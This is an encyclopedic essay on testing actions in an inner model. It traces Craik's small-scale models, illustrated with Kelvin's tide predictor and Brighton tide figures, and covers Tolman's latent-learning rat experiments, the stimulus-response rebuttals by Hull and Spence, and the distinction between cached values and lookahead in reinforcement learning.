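# Craik's Small-Scale Models, Tolman's Cognitive Maps and Dennett's Popperian Creatures: Testing Actions in an Inner Model

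## Trying out an action without performing it

Inner trial means testing a possible action on an internal model of the world before or instead of performing it. A person who pictures the five o'clock traffic on the motorway and takes the train instead has done this. Three twentieth-century authors gave the idea its best-known forms. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people think by running a small-scale model of outside events. The psychologist Edward Tolman concluded from experiments with rats that animals learn something like a map of their surroundings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later described creatures that reject bad actions internally and perform only the rest. It is hard to tell whether a given animal or machine does any of this, because an observer sees only the choice, and a good choice can have a much simpler cause.

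### Rats at a fork

In 1949 Tolman and Henry Gleitman ran an experiment with a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a fork. According to Blaisdell (2008), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, the box at the end of one arm was always dark and the box at the end of the other always lit. Both held the same amount of food. After training, the experimenters took the rats to a separate dark room and gave them shocks to the feet. Back in the maze, the rats avoided the dark box and went to the lit one. (The title of the original paper, as Ritchie (1964), in *Edward Chace Tolman*, lists it, speaks of shock "in one end-box", so the place of the shock may have resembled the dark arm more closely than any dark room would.)

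On Blaisdell's account, no turn at the fork had ever led to a shock. If the rats chose well because they worked something out, they needed to know two things. One was that a left turn, say, ends in the dark box, which they could learn during training. The other was that dark places now bring shocks, which they could learn only in the other room. No single experience contained both facts, so the rats had to combine them at the fork, before going down either arm, and use the result to choose which way to go. Craik had something of this sort in mind when he wrote that animals can represent danger before it comes, and so avoid it without "repeated bitter experience".

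That is a lot to credit to a rat, and there are cheaper explanations.

### Signals, results and the law of effect

Classical conditioning is learning that one event predicts another. Pavlov's dogs heard a bell before food arrived, and in time they responded to the bell much as they responded to the food. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) considers learning correlations between perceived events to be the essential feature of classical conditioning. Very few neurons are needed for it, since the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* can do it with 302.

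Instrumental conditioning is learning from the results of one's own actions. In the standard example, from the 1890s, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes with food in view outside. Depending on the box, a cat could get out by pushing the door, pressing a lever or pulling a string. At first, as Blaisdell recounts, the cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything. Over repeated trials they gradually dropped the useless movements and escaped faster, but Thorndike saw no sign that a cat understood how its movement opened the door.

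Godfrey-Smith points out that an animal capable only of classical conditioning might learn that food follows whenever a lever goes down, but that this knowledge would never make it press the lever. It would have to wait for a press to happen. In instrumental learning, a good result makes the animal more likely to repeat the action that produced it. Godfrey-Smith also reports the doubts of the neurobiologist Björn Brembs, who thinks that most experiments on associative learning fit either description, since an animal also perceives its own pressing and can associate that perception with food.

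In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) generalised his observations into the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, satisfaction during or soon after a response strengthens the bond between that response and the situation, so the response becomes more likely next time. Discomfort weakens the bond. Thorndike defined a satisfying state by behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve.

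Thorndike's law matters for inner trial because it gives the result of an act only one role, which is to strengthen or weaken a bond. Blaisdell gives the example of a child who lifts the lid of a cookie jar. On Thorndike's principle, the child lifts it because lifting it has been rewarded before, and the expectation of a cookie plays no part. Thorndike accepted this consequence and denied that the idea of an act, or a train of inference, can produce an act by its own power.

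Psychologists who followed this line, known as the stimulus-response school, agreed that learning connects responses to stimuli but disagreed about what forms the connection. John Watson rejected the law of effect and relied on how often and how recently a response had occurred. Clark Hull required that the response be accompanied by the reduction of a drive, such as hunger. B. F. Skinner defined a reinforcer as anything that raises the probability of a response, according to the summary in *The Effect of Unrewarded Exploration Upon Maze Learning in Rats* (Croake, 1963).

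The law of effect alone has trouble explaining the rats at the fork. Thorndike held that a shock ten or twenty seconds after an act has little or no effect on that act, and these rats got their shocks in another room after training was over, so there was no recent turn for the discomfort to weaken. But Thorndike also had a law of assimilation or analogy, by which a situation can call up a response that belongs to a similar one. A rat that learned to shrink from the dark room may shrink from the dark arm because the two look alike. If it can see from the fork which arm is dark, it could avoid that arm from fear of the dark alone, without working out where any turn leads. Blaisdell raises a related worry that the shock changed the outcome itself, from food to food plus shock, and that the altered outcome might have trained a new response in the ordinary way.

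An experiment by Strain, which Croake describes, is harder to dismiss in this way. Strain let rats explore a long wooden alley of six compartments with swinging doors between them. Patterns of tape on the doors were the only clue to direction. He then shocked the rats in a detached replica of one of the end boxes and put each rat back in the compartment where it had always started. Of 80 rats, 53 moved away from the end whose replica had brought the shock and 27 started towards it, where an even split would give 40 each way. Those that started towards it tended to turn back before they got there. To avoid that end, a rat had to know which door led towards it. It might have known this through a chain of signals, with each door pattern predicting the next compartment and the last one predicting the box. Such a chain could be called either classical conditioning over several steps or a simple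 map, and the choice is partly a matter of taste.

### Cached values and lookahead

Later research distinguished more clearly between two ways of choosing an action, using terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how any system can learn to choose actions that bring reward. An agent can store an estimate of how good each action is, called a cached value, built up from past rewards, and choose the action with the highest value. Or it can use lookahead, working out on a model what each available action would lead to and how desirable that would be. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* illustrates the two parts of such a model with a driver who knows that a left turn at this intersection leads to Cedar Street and has a view on how good it would be to arrive there. Researchers call choice by cached values "model-free" and choice by lookahead "model-based".

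Cached values and lookahead would rank the two turns differently at Tolman and Gleitman's fork. Both arms had been equally rewarding, so the cached values of the two turns would be about equal, and a shock in another room would not change them. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains that a cached value does not adjust until the agent meets the outcome again. An agent that relied only on cached values would have to enter the dark box at least once more before its estimate began to fall. With lookahead, it could change its choice on the first trial.

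The same lag occurs in everyday life. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes a smoker who decides to quit after a diagnosis of lung disease but still finds the sight of the packet hard to resist, because the old cached value of smoking remains. Lookahead avoids this lag but can require too much computation, since each action leads to further possible actions and the number of sequences multiplies. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* gives the example of chess, where even the best supercomputers cannot follow every line to the end of the game. An agent with limited time therefore has good reason to keep some cached values.

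Experimenters can look for this difference with a revaluation test, in which they train an animal to perform an action for some outcome, change the value of that outcome elsewhere, and observe the animal's first choices afterwards. In one such test, published in 1981 and described by Blaisdell, Adams and Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for food, then paired the food with a mild toxin away from the lever. Rats that had come to dislike the food were reluctant to press the lever from the moment they returned to the chamber. Because the illness had happened elsewhere, they could not have linked it with the lever or the chamber.

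Colwill and Rescorla (1985) trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar solution and the other for food pellets. After the experimenters paired one of the foods with a toxin, the rats cut back on the action that had earned it and kept up the other. A general dislike of the chamber could not produce this pattern. Balleine and Dickinson (1998) found the same thing without a toxin. They let rats feed on one of two flavours for an hour, then offered both levers but no food, so that nothing during the test could retrain the animals. The rats pressed less on the lever that had earned the flavour they had just eaten.

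These are good grounds for thinking that rats store what an action leads to as well as how well it has been rewarded. However, Blaisdell notes that in most such experiments the effect appears only if the rat has tasted the food again after the toxin treatment. Adams had failed to find the effect in earlier work because that step was missing. So the rat seems to know which action brings which food, but it has to taste the food again to learn how good it now is, which a thorough planner would not need to do.

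### Four questions about inner trial

Much of the disagreement about whether animals try things out in their heads comes from treating separate questions as one.

To try out an action without performing it, an agent first needs a model, meaning some internal process or record from which it could derive the action's consequences. A list of cached values doesn't provide this. How the agent acquired the model is a separate question. It may have explored without reward, learned while earning rewards, or got the model ready-made. Much of Tolman's dispute with the stimulus-response school was about this question, since most of the school held that animals learn nothing without reward. But an animal that learned its map without reward may still not use it.

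An agent can have an accurate model without consulting it when it acts. A smoker may know exactly what cigarettes do and still reach for the packet on seeing it. Revaluation tests help show whether an animal consults its model, because a model it never consulted could not change its first choice after an outcome's value changes.

Finally, an agent uses the model to reject an option only if a bad action comes up as a candidate, the agent assesses where it would lead, and that assessment stops the agent from performing it. Godfrey-Smith insists on an internal assessment of consequences because, if past experience only had to filter which actions an animal performs, classical conditioning would already qualify. A revaluation test does not establish that an animal rejects options in this way. A rat that is full of salty solution may press the salt lever less simply because the prospect of salt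 no longer attracts it, without having considered and rejected pressing it.

Having a model, making it, consulting it and using it to reject actions are separate things, as the example of a driver with a road map shows. Somebody else made the map, and it stays in the glove compartment on the daily commute. On the day the bridge closes, the driver may take it out, find one route that works and follow it without having rejected any others.

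### Craik, Tolman and Dennett

Kenneth Craik (1914–1945) studied the psychology and physiology of human thought. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the only book he published before his death, he tried to explain how a physical system could predict events. He complained that earlier mechanistic theories of mind had made little attempt to set out a definite plan of a mechanism that could do this. He started from machines that already made predictions, such as Kelvin's tide predictor, and proposed that the nervous system works on the same principle. He presented the ability to try out alternatives and pick the best as a benefit of having such a mechanism.

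Edward Tolman (1886–1959), who studied animal learning at Berkeley from 1918, wanted to know what a rat learns when it learns a maze. He also wanted to talk about purpose and knowledge while remaining a behaviourist. In the autobiographical sketch that Ritchie reprints, he objects that Thorndike's law has pleasure or displeasure shot at the animal "as from a squirt gun", with no real relation to what it was trying to reach. Tolman proposed instead that the rat learns a layout and acquires expectations about what leads to what. In *A Reply to Professor Guthrie*, he stressed that an expectation requires neither words nor consciousness. Ritchie explains that Tolman's terms stood for dispositions to behave in certain ways, not for particular processes in the brain, and that physiology could come later. Craik was asking about the internal machinery that Tolman was content to leave unspecified.

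The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) tried to explain how design, adaptation and meaning can arise in a wholly physical world. According to Godfrey-Smith, Dennett's answer is that every adaptive improvement comes from generate-and-test, a process that produces candidates and keeps those that pass a check. Natural selection and learning by the law of effect are both examples. In the 1990s, Dennett added inner trial to his scheme, in which the same process takes place inside the agent.

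The history does not support treating Craik, Tolman and Dennett as a single tradition, with Craik supplying the model, Tolman the evidence and Dennett the theory. Craik never mentions Tolman in the chapter that presents his hypothesis, although Tolman's main book had come out eleven years before his own, in 1932. He does mention Hull, a leading stimulus-response theorist, for building models that showed conditioning. Tolman closes his 1952 sketch with a long list of debts, to his students, his Harvard teachers, the Gestalt psychologists, Kurt Lewin and Egon Brunswik among others, but does not include Craik. Dennett came to the subject through a 1975 paper, "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", which defends the kind of principle that Tolman had spent years attacking. In revising Dennett's scheme, Godfrey-Smith separates map-makers of Tolman's sort from creatures that test actions internally.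 He tentatively suggests that bees can map their surroundings but lack a rich notion of cause, which he suspects internal testing may depend on.

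## Craik's proposal that thought runs a small-scale model

An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will carry a train before building it. Craik begins his chapter on the nature of thought by asking what such reasoning consists of, and he finds three steps. The engineer first translates the outside situation into words, numbers or other symbols, such as the weight of the train and the length of a girder. The engineer then reasons from these to further symbols, such as a figure for the strain on the girder. Finally, the engineer translates the result back into events by building the bridge to the design. Where there is nothing to build, it is enough to recognise that a prediction has come true, as an astronomer does when an eclipse occurs when expected.

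The engineer reaches roughly the answer that building and testing the bridge would have given. Craik thought the engineer does this using a mental model in place of a real bridge, much as the prediction machines with which Craik began use physical models. He defined a model as a physical or chemical system with a relation-structure similar to that of the process it imitates. By relation-structure he meant only that the model works in the same way as its target "in the aspects under consideration at any moment", so it need not look like the target. A model is useful because it is cheaper, quicker or more convenient to work with. The designers of the liner *Queen Mary*, for example, tested a model in a tank instead of trying out their plans on full-size liners.

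Craik proposed that the sense organs translate outside events into patterns of nerve activity, which excite other patterns, and that the result excites the muscles. He thought a nervous system has an advantage over most models because it only has to produce combinations of active nerve paths, which don't have to hold together as physical objects, so it can represent far more than anyone could build. Someone who tries to find out whether the whole numbers go on for ever by piling up bricks, for example, will soon run out of bricks, or the pile will fall over.

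Parts of Craik's proposal were not new. He credited John Dewey and other pragmatist philosophers with seeing how much prediction helps an organism adapt. Another pragmatist, Charles Sanders Peirce, wrote in 1896 that a reasoner forms a diagram of the situation described in the premises and performs "mental experiments upon the diagram" (quoted in *What are mental models?*, an introduction to a later theory of reasoning). But Peirce was explaining how people reach conclusions, and his diagram did not require a physical mechanism. According to Williams (2018), in *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, Craik's argument from the way engineers predict things to the way brains do was plausibly original.

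### Kelvin's tide predictor

Craik's clearest example is the tide predictor, which William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed in the early 1870s. The height of the tide at a port is very nearly a sum of simple oscillations. Woodworth (2020), in *Tide prediction machines at the Liverpool Tidal Institute*, writes each one as *h* cos(*ωt* − *g*), where *h* is the size of the oscillation, *ω* its speed, *t* the time and *g* its lag, which fixes when it peaks. The speeds come from astronomy and are the same at every port, but the sizes and lags differ.

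Three oscillations are enough to illustrate the method. The largest comes from the moon and the second from the sun, and the third reflects the moon's changing distance from the earth. NOAA, the American ocean agency, lists their speeds as 28.984, 30 and 28.440 degrees an hour. For Brighton Marina in southern England, Warwick-Champion and Dhoop (2025), in *Tide Predictions 2026*, give their sizes as 2.170, 0.701 and 0.411 metres. If the clock starts at a moment when all three peak together, the lags drop out:

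height above mean sea level = 2.170 cos(28.984*t*) + 0.701 cos(30*t*) + 0.411 cos(28.440*t*)

with *t* in hours and the angles in degrees. The table works this out for the first high water, the low water after it, and a high water about a week later.

| Hours from start | Moon | Sun | Moon's distance | Height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.170 | +0.701 | +0.411 | +3.282 |
| 6.21 | −2.170 | −0.697 | −0.410 | −3.277 |
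| 173.89 | +2.170 | −0.700 | −0.033 | +1.437 |

The sun's oscillation gains about one degree an hour on the moon's, so after a week the two oppose each other and high water is less than half as high. Using only the first two terms, high water is 2.87 metres when the sun and moon reinforce each other and 1.47 metres when they oppose each other. Warwick-Champion and Dhoop list averages of 2.86 and 1.46 metres above mean sea level for those two conditions.

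Kelvin's machine does this sum with wheels, one for each oscillation, and each wheel has a pin in it. The pin's distance from the centre sets the size of the oscillation, its starting angle sets the lag, and the number of gear teeth sets the speed. As the wheel turns, the pin drives a pulley up and down. One wire, fixed at one end, runs over and under all the pulleys, so its free end adds up their movements. The American Mathematical Society's *Fourier Analysis of Ocean Tides III* explains that the free end moves by exactly twice the sum, which only changes the scale. A pen at that end draws the tide on a moving strip of paper.

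Craik's three steps are all present here. Translation starts with a gauge that records the tide at the port. Someone then analyses the record into its component oscillations and sets the pins to match, a routine outlined in the Science Museum's *Model to Demonstrate Combination of Tidal Constituents, 1872*. The second step is turning the crank, which moves the pins and pulleys to new positions with no water involved. In the third, the operator reads the pen's curve as heights and times and enters them in a tide table, and a sailor later finds the sea at the height listed for that time.

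### The organism's own possible actions

A tide predictor makes no choices, so it doesn't need to model its own actions. Craik proposes that an organism would have a small-scale model of the outside world "and of its own possible actions". The organism needs the second part to use the model to choose what to do.

Suppose a skipper at Brighton has a boat that can leave harbour only when the water is at least a metre above mean sea level. The machine predicts 3.28 metres above mean level at the start and about the same distance below it six hours later. These heights are the same whatever the skipper does, so by themselves they do not favour one departure time over another. The skipper also has to represent leaving now and leaving in six hours, and work out what would happen to the boat in each case. An agent with only a forecast can prepare for what is coming, but to compare options it needs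 a model that takes an action as input and gives different results for different actions.

Such a model has to represent causes correctly. In Williams's example, an observer who knows only that the states of a light bulb and its switch are correlated can predict either from the other. But breaking the bulb does not move the switch, and an agent that knew only the correlation could not work this out. The example gives some support to Godfrey-Smith's suspicion that testing actions internally requires a notion of cause.

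The clause about actions also keeps Craik's proposal from applying to nearly everything. Read loosely, his three steps in the brain fit a conditioned reflex. A bell excites one pattern in a dog's brain, that pattern excites another by association, and the dog salivates. Williams decides against calling this a small-scale model, because the word adds nothing to the explanation that the dog has learned a correlation. Williams thinks Craik meant an ability to predict the results of many possible interventions, including ones the agent has never tried. He calls this "counterfactual competence". He supports this reading with a passage, published after Craik's death, that distinguishes behaviour that continues with whatever has worked so far from behaviour directed at a goal the agent envisages. Craik thought the second kind presumably requires models, if it has a basis in the brain. This distinction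 is similar to the one between cached values and lookahead.

Craik says the organism can try out alternatives and "conclude which is the best of them", but he does not explain in the chapter where the alternatives come from or what makes one of them best. A perfect model of the tide and the boat would predict a safe departure and a grounding equally well, but it would not supply the preference for staying afloat.

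### What makes one thing a model of another

Defining a model as anything with a relation-structure similar to its target's seems far too broad. For example, three pebbles ordered by weight share a structure with three high tides ordered by height, but nobody could forecast a tide from the pebbles.

A more exact version of the definition has the same problem. Williams takes it from the philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, who call the relation second-order resemblance. Two systems of objects and relations resemble each other in this sense if at least some objects in the first can be matched one-to-one with objects in the second, and at least some relations can be too, so that whenever a relation holds between objects in the first system, the matching relation holds between the matching objects in the second. The pebbles meet this condition because "heavier than" matches "higher than".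 Williams also reports three objections from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The first is that everything resembles everything else in some respect. The second is that everything resembles itself, though few things represent themselves. The third is that resemblance is always mutual and representation is not, since a sitter resembles their portrait but does not represent it.

Craik knew that shared structure is common. He gives the example of a pool emptying and a cat's electrified fur losing its charge, which run in parallel though neither is useful for predicting the other. He thought such parallels exist because the whole physical world is made of a few kinds of basic particle. He also accepted that the tide has as good a claim to model a tide-predicting machine as the reverse, since the two share the same relation-structure. The "only logical distinction", he wrote, lies in cheapness,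 speed and convenience. But cheapness and convenience depend on what someone wants to do with the model, so this distinction already assumes a user.

Craik's qualification about the aspects under consideration excludes the pebbles once the aspect is the height of the water at each moment, but it also requires somebody to do the considering. The tide predictor has an operator to do this, but a rat's brain does not. Behaviourists of Craik's time distrusted inner representations partly because a representation seemed to need a reader, and an inner reader would have to be as clever as the animal whose behaviour it was meant to explain.

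A model can match two things almost equally well even after we fix the aspect in which they are compared. The tables by Warwick-Champion and Dhoop include another station, Arun Platform, where the three oscillations measure 1.960, 0.629 and 0.374 metres. These are the Brighton figures reduced by a tenth, to within a centimetre, and the lags agree to within about a degree. A machine set up for Brighton therefore matches the relation-structure of the tide at Arun Platform almost as well as that of the tide at Brighton, and we can't tell from structure alone which of the two it models.

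Craik suggested that lifeless nature perhaps comes nearest to having small-scale models when the first trickle from a mountain spring finds a way down to the sea and smooths a channel for the larger stream that follows. The trickle resembles a model in coming first and being small. But it cuts the stream's course, whereas a tide predictor has no effect on the sea. The trickle also tests a route only by flowing down it, which makes it closer to ordinary trial and error than to inner trial.

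Later authors included the user in the definition of a model. According to Podnieks (2018), in *Philosophy of Modeling*, the philosopher Leo Apostel proposed in 1960 that someone uses one system as a model of another when they get information about the second from the first and the two do not interact, directly or indirectly. This definition excludes the trickle, but taken strictly it would also exclude brains, which constantly interact with the world they model. In 1965 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who knew Craik's work, gave a simpler definition, in which one thing is a model of another for a given observer to the extent that the observer can use it to answer questions about the other. Minsky included questions about a "hypothetical experiment" that a creature answers without performing the experiment, which is very nearly inner trial.

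A definition that needs an observer still seems hard to apply to brains. Williams and Colling (2017), in *From symbols to icons*, reply that the user can be the rest of the system, rather than a person or an inner reader, as long as that system uses the model to coordinate its behaviour with the target. Their slogan is "no representation without exploitation". A map of London resembles itself and countless other things, but a traveller on the way to King's Cross exploits only its resemblance to London.

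This suggests a test, which Williams adapts from the philosophers Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski. If an agent succeeds because its model resembles the target, then changing the resemblance should change how well the agent does. The tide predictor passes this test. If the sun's pin starts half a turn out, the predicted height of the first high water falls from 3.28 metres to 1.88, and a captain who relied on it might stay in port for no reason. The pebbles fail because nobody's success depends on how they are arranged. The test is harder to run on a brain, but it at least makes the question one about causes.

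Williams breaks the tie between Brighton and Arun Platform by appealing to history. On this view, a model is about whatever part of the world was causally involved in producing it, so the machine models Brighton because a gauge there supplied the settings. Others say that a model is about whatever the agent uses it to deal with. Williams objects that people can run a model without dealing with its target at all. This happens in inner trial, as when a skipper imagines leaving at low water, stays in harbour and never meets the sandbank. History seems the better guide to what a brain's model is about, though the test of exploitation seems better for judging whether the brain uses the model.

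Craik conceded that any working model is "bound somewhere to break down", since it differs from its target. This could make his hypothesis very hard to refute. If every failure may count as lying outside the aspects under consideration, no mistake by a rat or a person could be evidence that they had no model. Naming the aspects beforehand avoids this problem. The three cosines for Brighton, for example, model ordinary high waters decently but extremes poorly, because they never add up to more than 3.28 metres, whereas the highest astronomical tide in the tables is 3.72 metres above mean sea level. Adding wheels to include more oscillations helps. Kelvin's first machine had ten oscillations, and the largest that Woodworth lists had 62. But gears with whole numbers of teeth can only approximate the true speeds, so operators usually had to set the machine up again for each year. Arthur Doodson,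 who oversaw the building of many of these machines, also doubted that any number of wheels could model the tides in estuaries.

### Craik's later work and his readers

During the war, Craik worked in Cambridge on how people operate military control panels and cockpits, according to the Science Museum Group's *Craik, Kenneth James William 1914*. He came to think of the brain as part of a control system. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with its setting and acts on the difference, and a gunner following an aircraft corrects the aim of the gun in a similar way. But nerve signals take time, so a gunner who only reacted would always aim behind the target. In work published after his death, which Williams quotes, Craik suggested that the brain models the sequence of events and so works out the result before it happens.

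This is prediction but not inner trial, because the gunner need not compare one action with another. Williams had earlier read Craik as mainly interested in planning, but later decided that planning was only part of Craik's interest, because Craik's examples include anti-aircraft predictors and because Craik thought this kind of prediction is widespread among animals. Craik's idea of a model is therefore broader than inner trial, and evidence that a brain predicts something is not by itself evidence that it tries out actions.

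The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird did the most to make "mental models" a standard term, with his 1983 book of that title. Johnson-Laird (2010), *Mental models and human reasoning*, argues that people reason by envisaging the possibilities that fit what they know, rather than by applying formal rules like those of logic. The introduction *What are mental models?* illustrates the difference with a ball on a table. A model with the ball above the table also shows that the table is under the ball, but the formula onTop(ball, table) is a string of symbols, and inspecting it does not reveal this. The theory also predicts that the more possibilities a problem requires people to consider, the longer they take and the more often they overlook one.

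These models are rather different from Craik's. Each represents a single possibility and can include a symbol for "not", which is unlike anything in an arrangement of pulleys. The introduction says that mental models are not physics simulations, although Craik's bridge and tide examples come close to that. It also says that Craik thought human reasoning rested on verbal rules. That fits badly with his chapter, where he complains that people who count only words as symbols leave inference a mystery. Podnieks stresses another difference, that Craik meant his account to cover scientific and mathematical models of any size as well as everyday reasoning.

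Williams connects Craik with predictive processing, a theory of the brain that became influential in the 2000s and 2010s. In Williams's summary, its central claim is that brains work to reduce the mismatch between the sensory input their models predict and the input they actually get. The theory resembles Craik's in its use of models and prediction. But a brain could be very good at predicting its next sensation without ever comparing two actions, so the theory would need something more to support inner trial. It does offer an account of how the brain acquires its model, which is that prediction errors correct it. Craik hardly addressed this question. He said only that it was possible for a brain with randomly connected synapses to become orderly enough "as a result of experience", and he did not specify what kind of experience that would take.

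## Latent learning: acquiring a map without reward

Craik left open how experience gives a brain its model, and Tolman had an answer. He thought a rat could learn its way around a maze simply by being in it, without the relevant reward that most stimulus-response psychologists considered necessary. This learning is latent, meaning that it shows in behaviour only once the animal has a reason to use it. In the autobiographical sketch that Ritchie reprints, Tolman says the crucial early evidence came from experiments on latent learning that Hugh Blodgett began at Berkeley.

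### Rats that found the food late

Blodgett (1929) sent three groups of hungry rats through a six-unit maze once a day and counted how often they entered blind alleys. One group found food in the end box every day, another only from the third day on, and the last only from the seventh day on. On days when the box was empty, the rats ate later in their home cages.

The rats that always found food made gradually fewer errors. In the other two groups, errors hardly fell while the box was empty, then dropped steeply in the days just after the first meal there. Croake (1973), in *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, reports that the rats fed from the seventh day entered as many blind alleys that day as on the first, but almost immediately afterwards made about as few errors as the rats that had always found food.

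Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) repeated the experiment with more rats and a harder maze of 14 T-shaped units. One group always found food, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. Over the 22 days graphed in Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, the rats that never found food improved little. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the group that first found food on day 11 was doing as well by day 12 as the group that had found it every day.

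The speed of this change is hard to explain on the theory that reward strengthens the right turns. When a late-fed rat entered the maze on day 12, it had been fed after only one run, like an always-fed rat on day 2. On that theory, the late-fed rats should have run about as badly on day 12 as the always-fed rats did on day 2. Instead they ran as well as rats that had been fed after eleven runs, so their ten unfed runs must have contributed something.

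The rats may have gained something other than a map from their ten days in the maze. They may simply have become calmer, and calm rats may learn faster from their first meal. Philip Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, points out that this design has no proper control for such effects. Control rats that wait in a plain box don't get the experience of travelling through a maze, and those that practise in a different maze may learn turns that interfere with the new ones. He adds that when Reynolds repeated Blodgett's experiment, the unfed rats improved before any food appeared, so their learning was not entirely hidden.

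### Food on the left, water on the right

Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt used a simpler maze at the University of Iowa. Spence was Hull's ally and a leading opponent of Tolman, yet Tolman thought their experiment was probably the best demonstration of latent learning. The maze was a Y with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. During training the rats had eaten and drunk their fill, but they ran anyway because the experimenters moved them to a living cage with other rats after each run. Each rat made four runs a day for seven days, two to each side. The experimenters then made half the rats hungry and the other half thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats chose the food side more often than not, and the thirsty rats the water side.

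An agent that relied on cached values could not have done this. A standard rule for updating the cached value Q of an action *a* after each try is

Q(*a*) := Q(*a*) + α(*r* − Q(*a*))

where *r* is the reward just received and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the old value moves towards the new reward. Suppose that joining the other rats is worth 0.2, that α is 0.2 and that both values start at zero. The first visit to the left raises Q(left) to 0.04, the second raises it to 0.072 and the third to 0.098. After *n* visits the value is *r*(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ), which comes to 0.19 after the 14 visits each rat made to that side. The rat also made 14 visits to the right, for the same reward, so Q(right) is 0.19 too.

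Another agent, by contrast, has stored "left leads to food, right leads to water". When it is hungry, food is worth 1 to it and water is worth 0. When it is thirsty, these values are reversed.

| | Left | Right | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values, hungry or thirsty | 0.19 | 0.19 | coin toss |
| Lookahead, hungry | 1 | 0 | left |
| Lookahead, thirsty | 0 | 1 | right |

Any reward that is the same on both sides produces a tie, so the particular numbers don't matter. The cached-value agent has to be fed to break the tie. If it goes left while hungry and finds food worth 1, Q(left) rises to 0.35, and it favours the left from then on. The rats favoured the correct side before being fed this way, though only as a statistical tendency.

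Croake adds two details, only the first of which helps Tolman. Rats that had leaned towards the food side during training were made thirsty for the test, and rats that had leaned towards the water were made hungry, so any habit left over from training would have sent them the wrong way. But when the experimenters swapped hunger and thirst the next day, the rats failed to change sides, whereas an agent that consulted its map every time would have switched. Cached values could explain this failure if the rats had eaten or drunk on the first test, since a single meal on the left is enough to raise the cached value of going left.

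### Hull's and Spence's explanation

Hull proposed a way for the end of the maze to influence what a rat does at the beginning, without crediting the rat with knowledge. A rat that eats in the end box chews, licks and salivates there. Through classical conditioning, the sight and smell of the box come to trigger fragments of these responses before the rat has food in its mouth. Corridors that lead to the box or resemble it come to do the same, more weakly. Hull called such a fragment an anticipatory goal response. The rat can feel itself making these movements, and the feeling can act as a stimulus like any other. In Spence's version, anticipatory goal responses also make the rat more eager to act.

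According to Croake, the latent-learning experiments led Hull to add a factor for incentive to his theory. Put simply, the tendency to make a response became a product:

tendency = habit strength × drive × incentive

Suppose that after ten days without food in the maze, a rat's habit strength is 0.5 for the correct turn at some junction and 0.4 for the turn into the blind alley. Incentive is low because the end box is empty. If drive times incentive is 0.2, the two tendencies are 0.10 and 0.08, and moment-to-moment variation in the rat's behaviour could easily hide the difference. One meal raises the incentive. If drive times incentive rises to 1, the tendencies become 0.5 and 0.4. The gap is now five times as wide, so errors drop suddenly although no habit has changed. Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale proposed much the same mechanism, which Philip Jensen considered the most satisfactory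 of the explanations based on reinforcement. In their version, the first meal attaches a food drive to the sights of the maze, which multiplies a small existing difference in habit.

This explains Blodgett's maze quite well, but not the Y-maze, where the habits of turning left and right are equally strong and stay equal when multiplied by the same incentive. To break the tie, Spence had to assume that the anticipatory responses differed, with traces of eating attached to the left arm and traces of drinking to the right, and that hunger brought out the eating responses and thirst the drinking ones. A hungry rat looking left would then start to chew a little and be drawn that way.

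By this point the two sides were closer than their language suggests. Tolman thought the rat acquires an expectancy, a readiness for one thing to lead to another, and that a door that has led to food comes to look somewhat different to the rat from one that has led to a shock. Spence's anticipatory chewing is also learned. It occurs at the fork, depends on what lies down each arm and influences the choice, and it has the advantage of being a definite bodily event. But rats that were full during training presumably ate little or nothing in the maze, so it isn't obvious when they would have learned to chew in anticipation.

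### Rewards that nobody meant to give

Hull's explanation still required some reward during the unfed days, because without it the correct turns would have no habit strength to multiply. The experimenter lifts the rat out of the end box after each run, and *Tell me why*, a review of research on memory, treats getting out of the maze as a small reward. Croake raises the same worry about a later version of the Y-maze experiment. MacCorquodale and Meehl let hungry rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze with no food or water in it. The rats came to avoid the blind alleys, and MacCorquodale and Meehl suggested that getting out of a dead end may itself be rewarding.

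Hidden rewards of this kind could explain why a rat takes the route through a maze with one exit, but they explain much less about the Y-maze, where both arms led to the same trip to the same companions.

Buxton (1940) tried to prevent the end box from becoming attractive. He let rats explore a maze of 12 T-shaped units for three nights, putting them in and taking them out at various points. He then made each rat hungry, placed it directly in the end box for a few bites of food and moved it to the start. The rats that had explored still did better than rats that had not.

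John Seward (1949) used a similar procedure in a single-T maze with two different end boxes. His rats explored it for half an hour on each of three days. On the fourth day, they had a few more minutes in the maze and a wait in another box. Seward then placed each rat by hand in one of the end boxes, where it ate. When he put the rats at the start, most went to the box where they had just eaten. Rats that had not explored beforehand chose no better than chance. The meal could not have strengthened the correct turn, because the rat had not made a turn to get to it. When either the cues inside the maze or the view of the room outside was missing, the rats' choices fell to chance.

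Croake's account of Tolman and Gleitman's experiment fits this pattern and specifies where the rats were shocked. The experimenters carried the two end boxes to another room, fed each rat in one and shocked it in the other, then put the boxes back in the maze. Of the 25 rats, 22 turned away from the box where they had been shocked. Because the rats had visited that box in training, the experiment is a better test of whether they knew where each turn led than if they had been shocked in an unrelated dark room.

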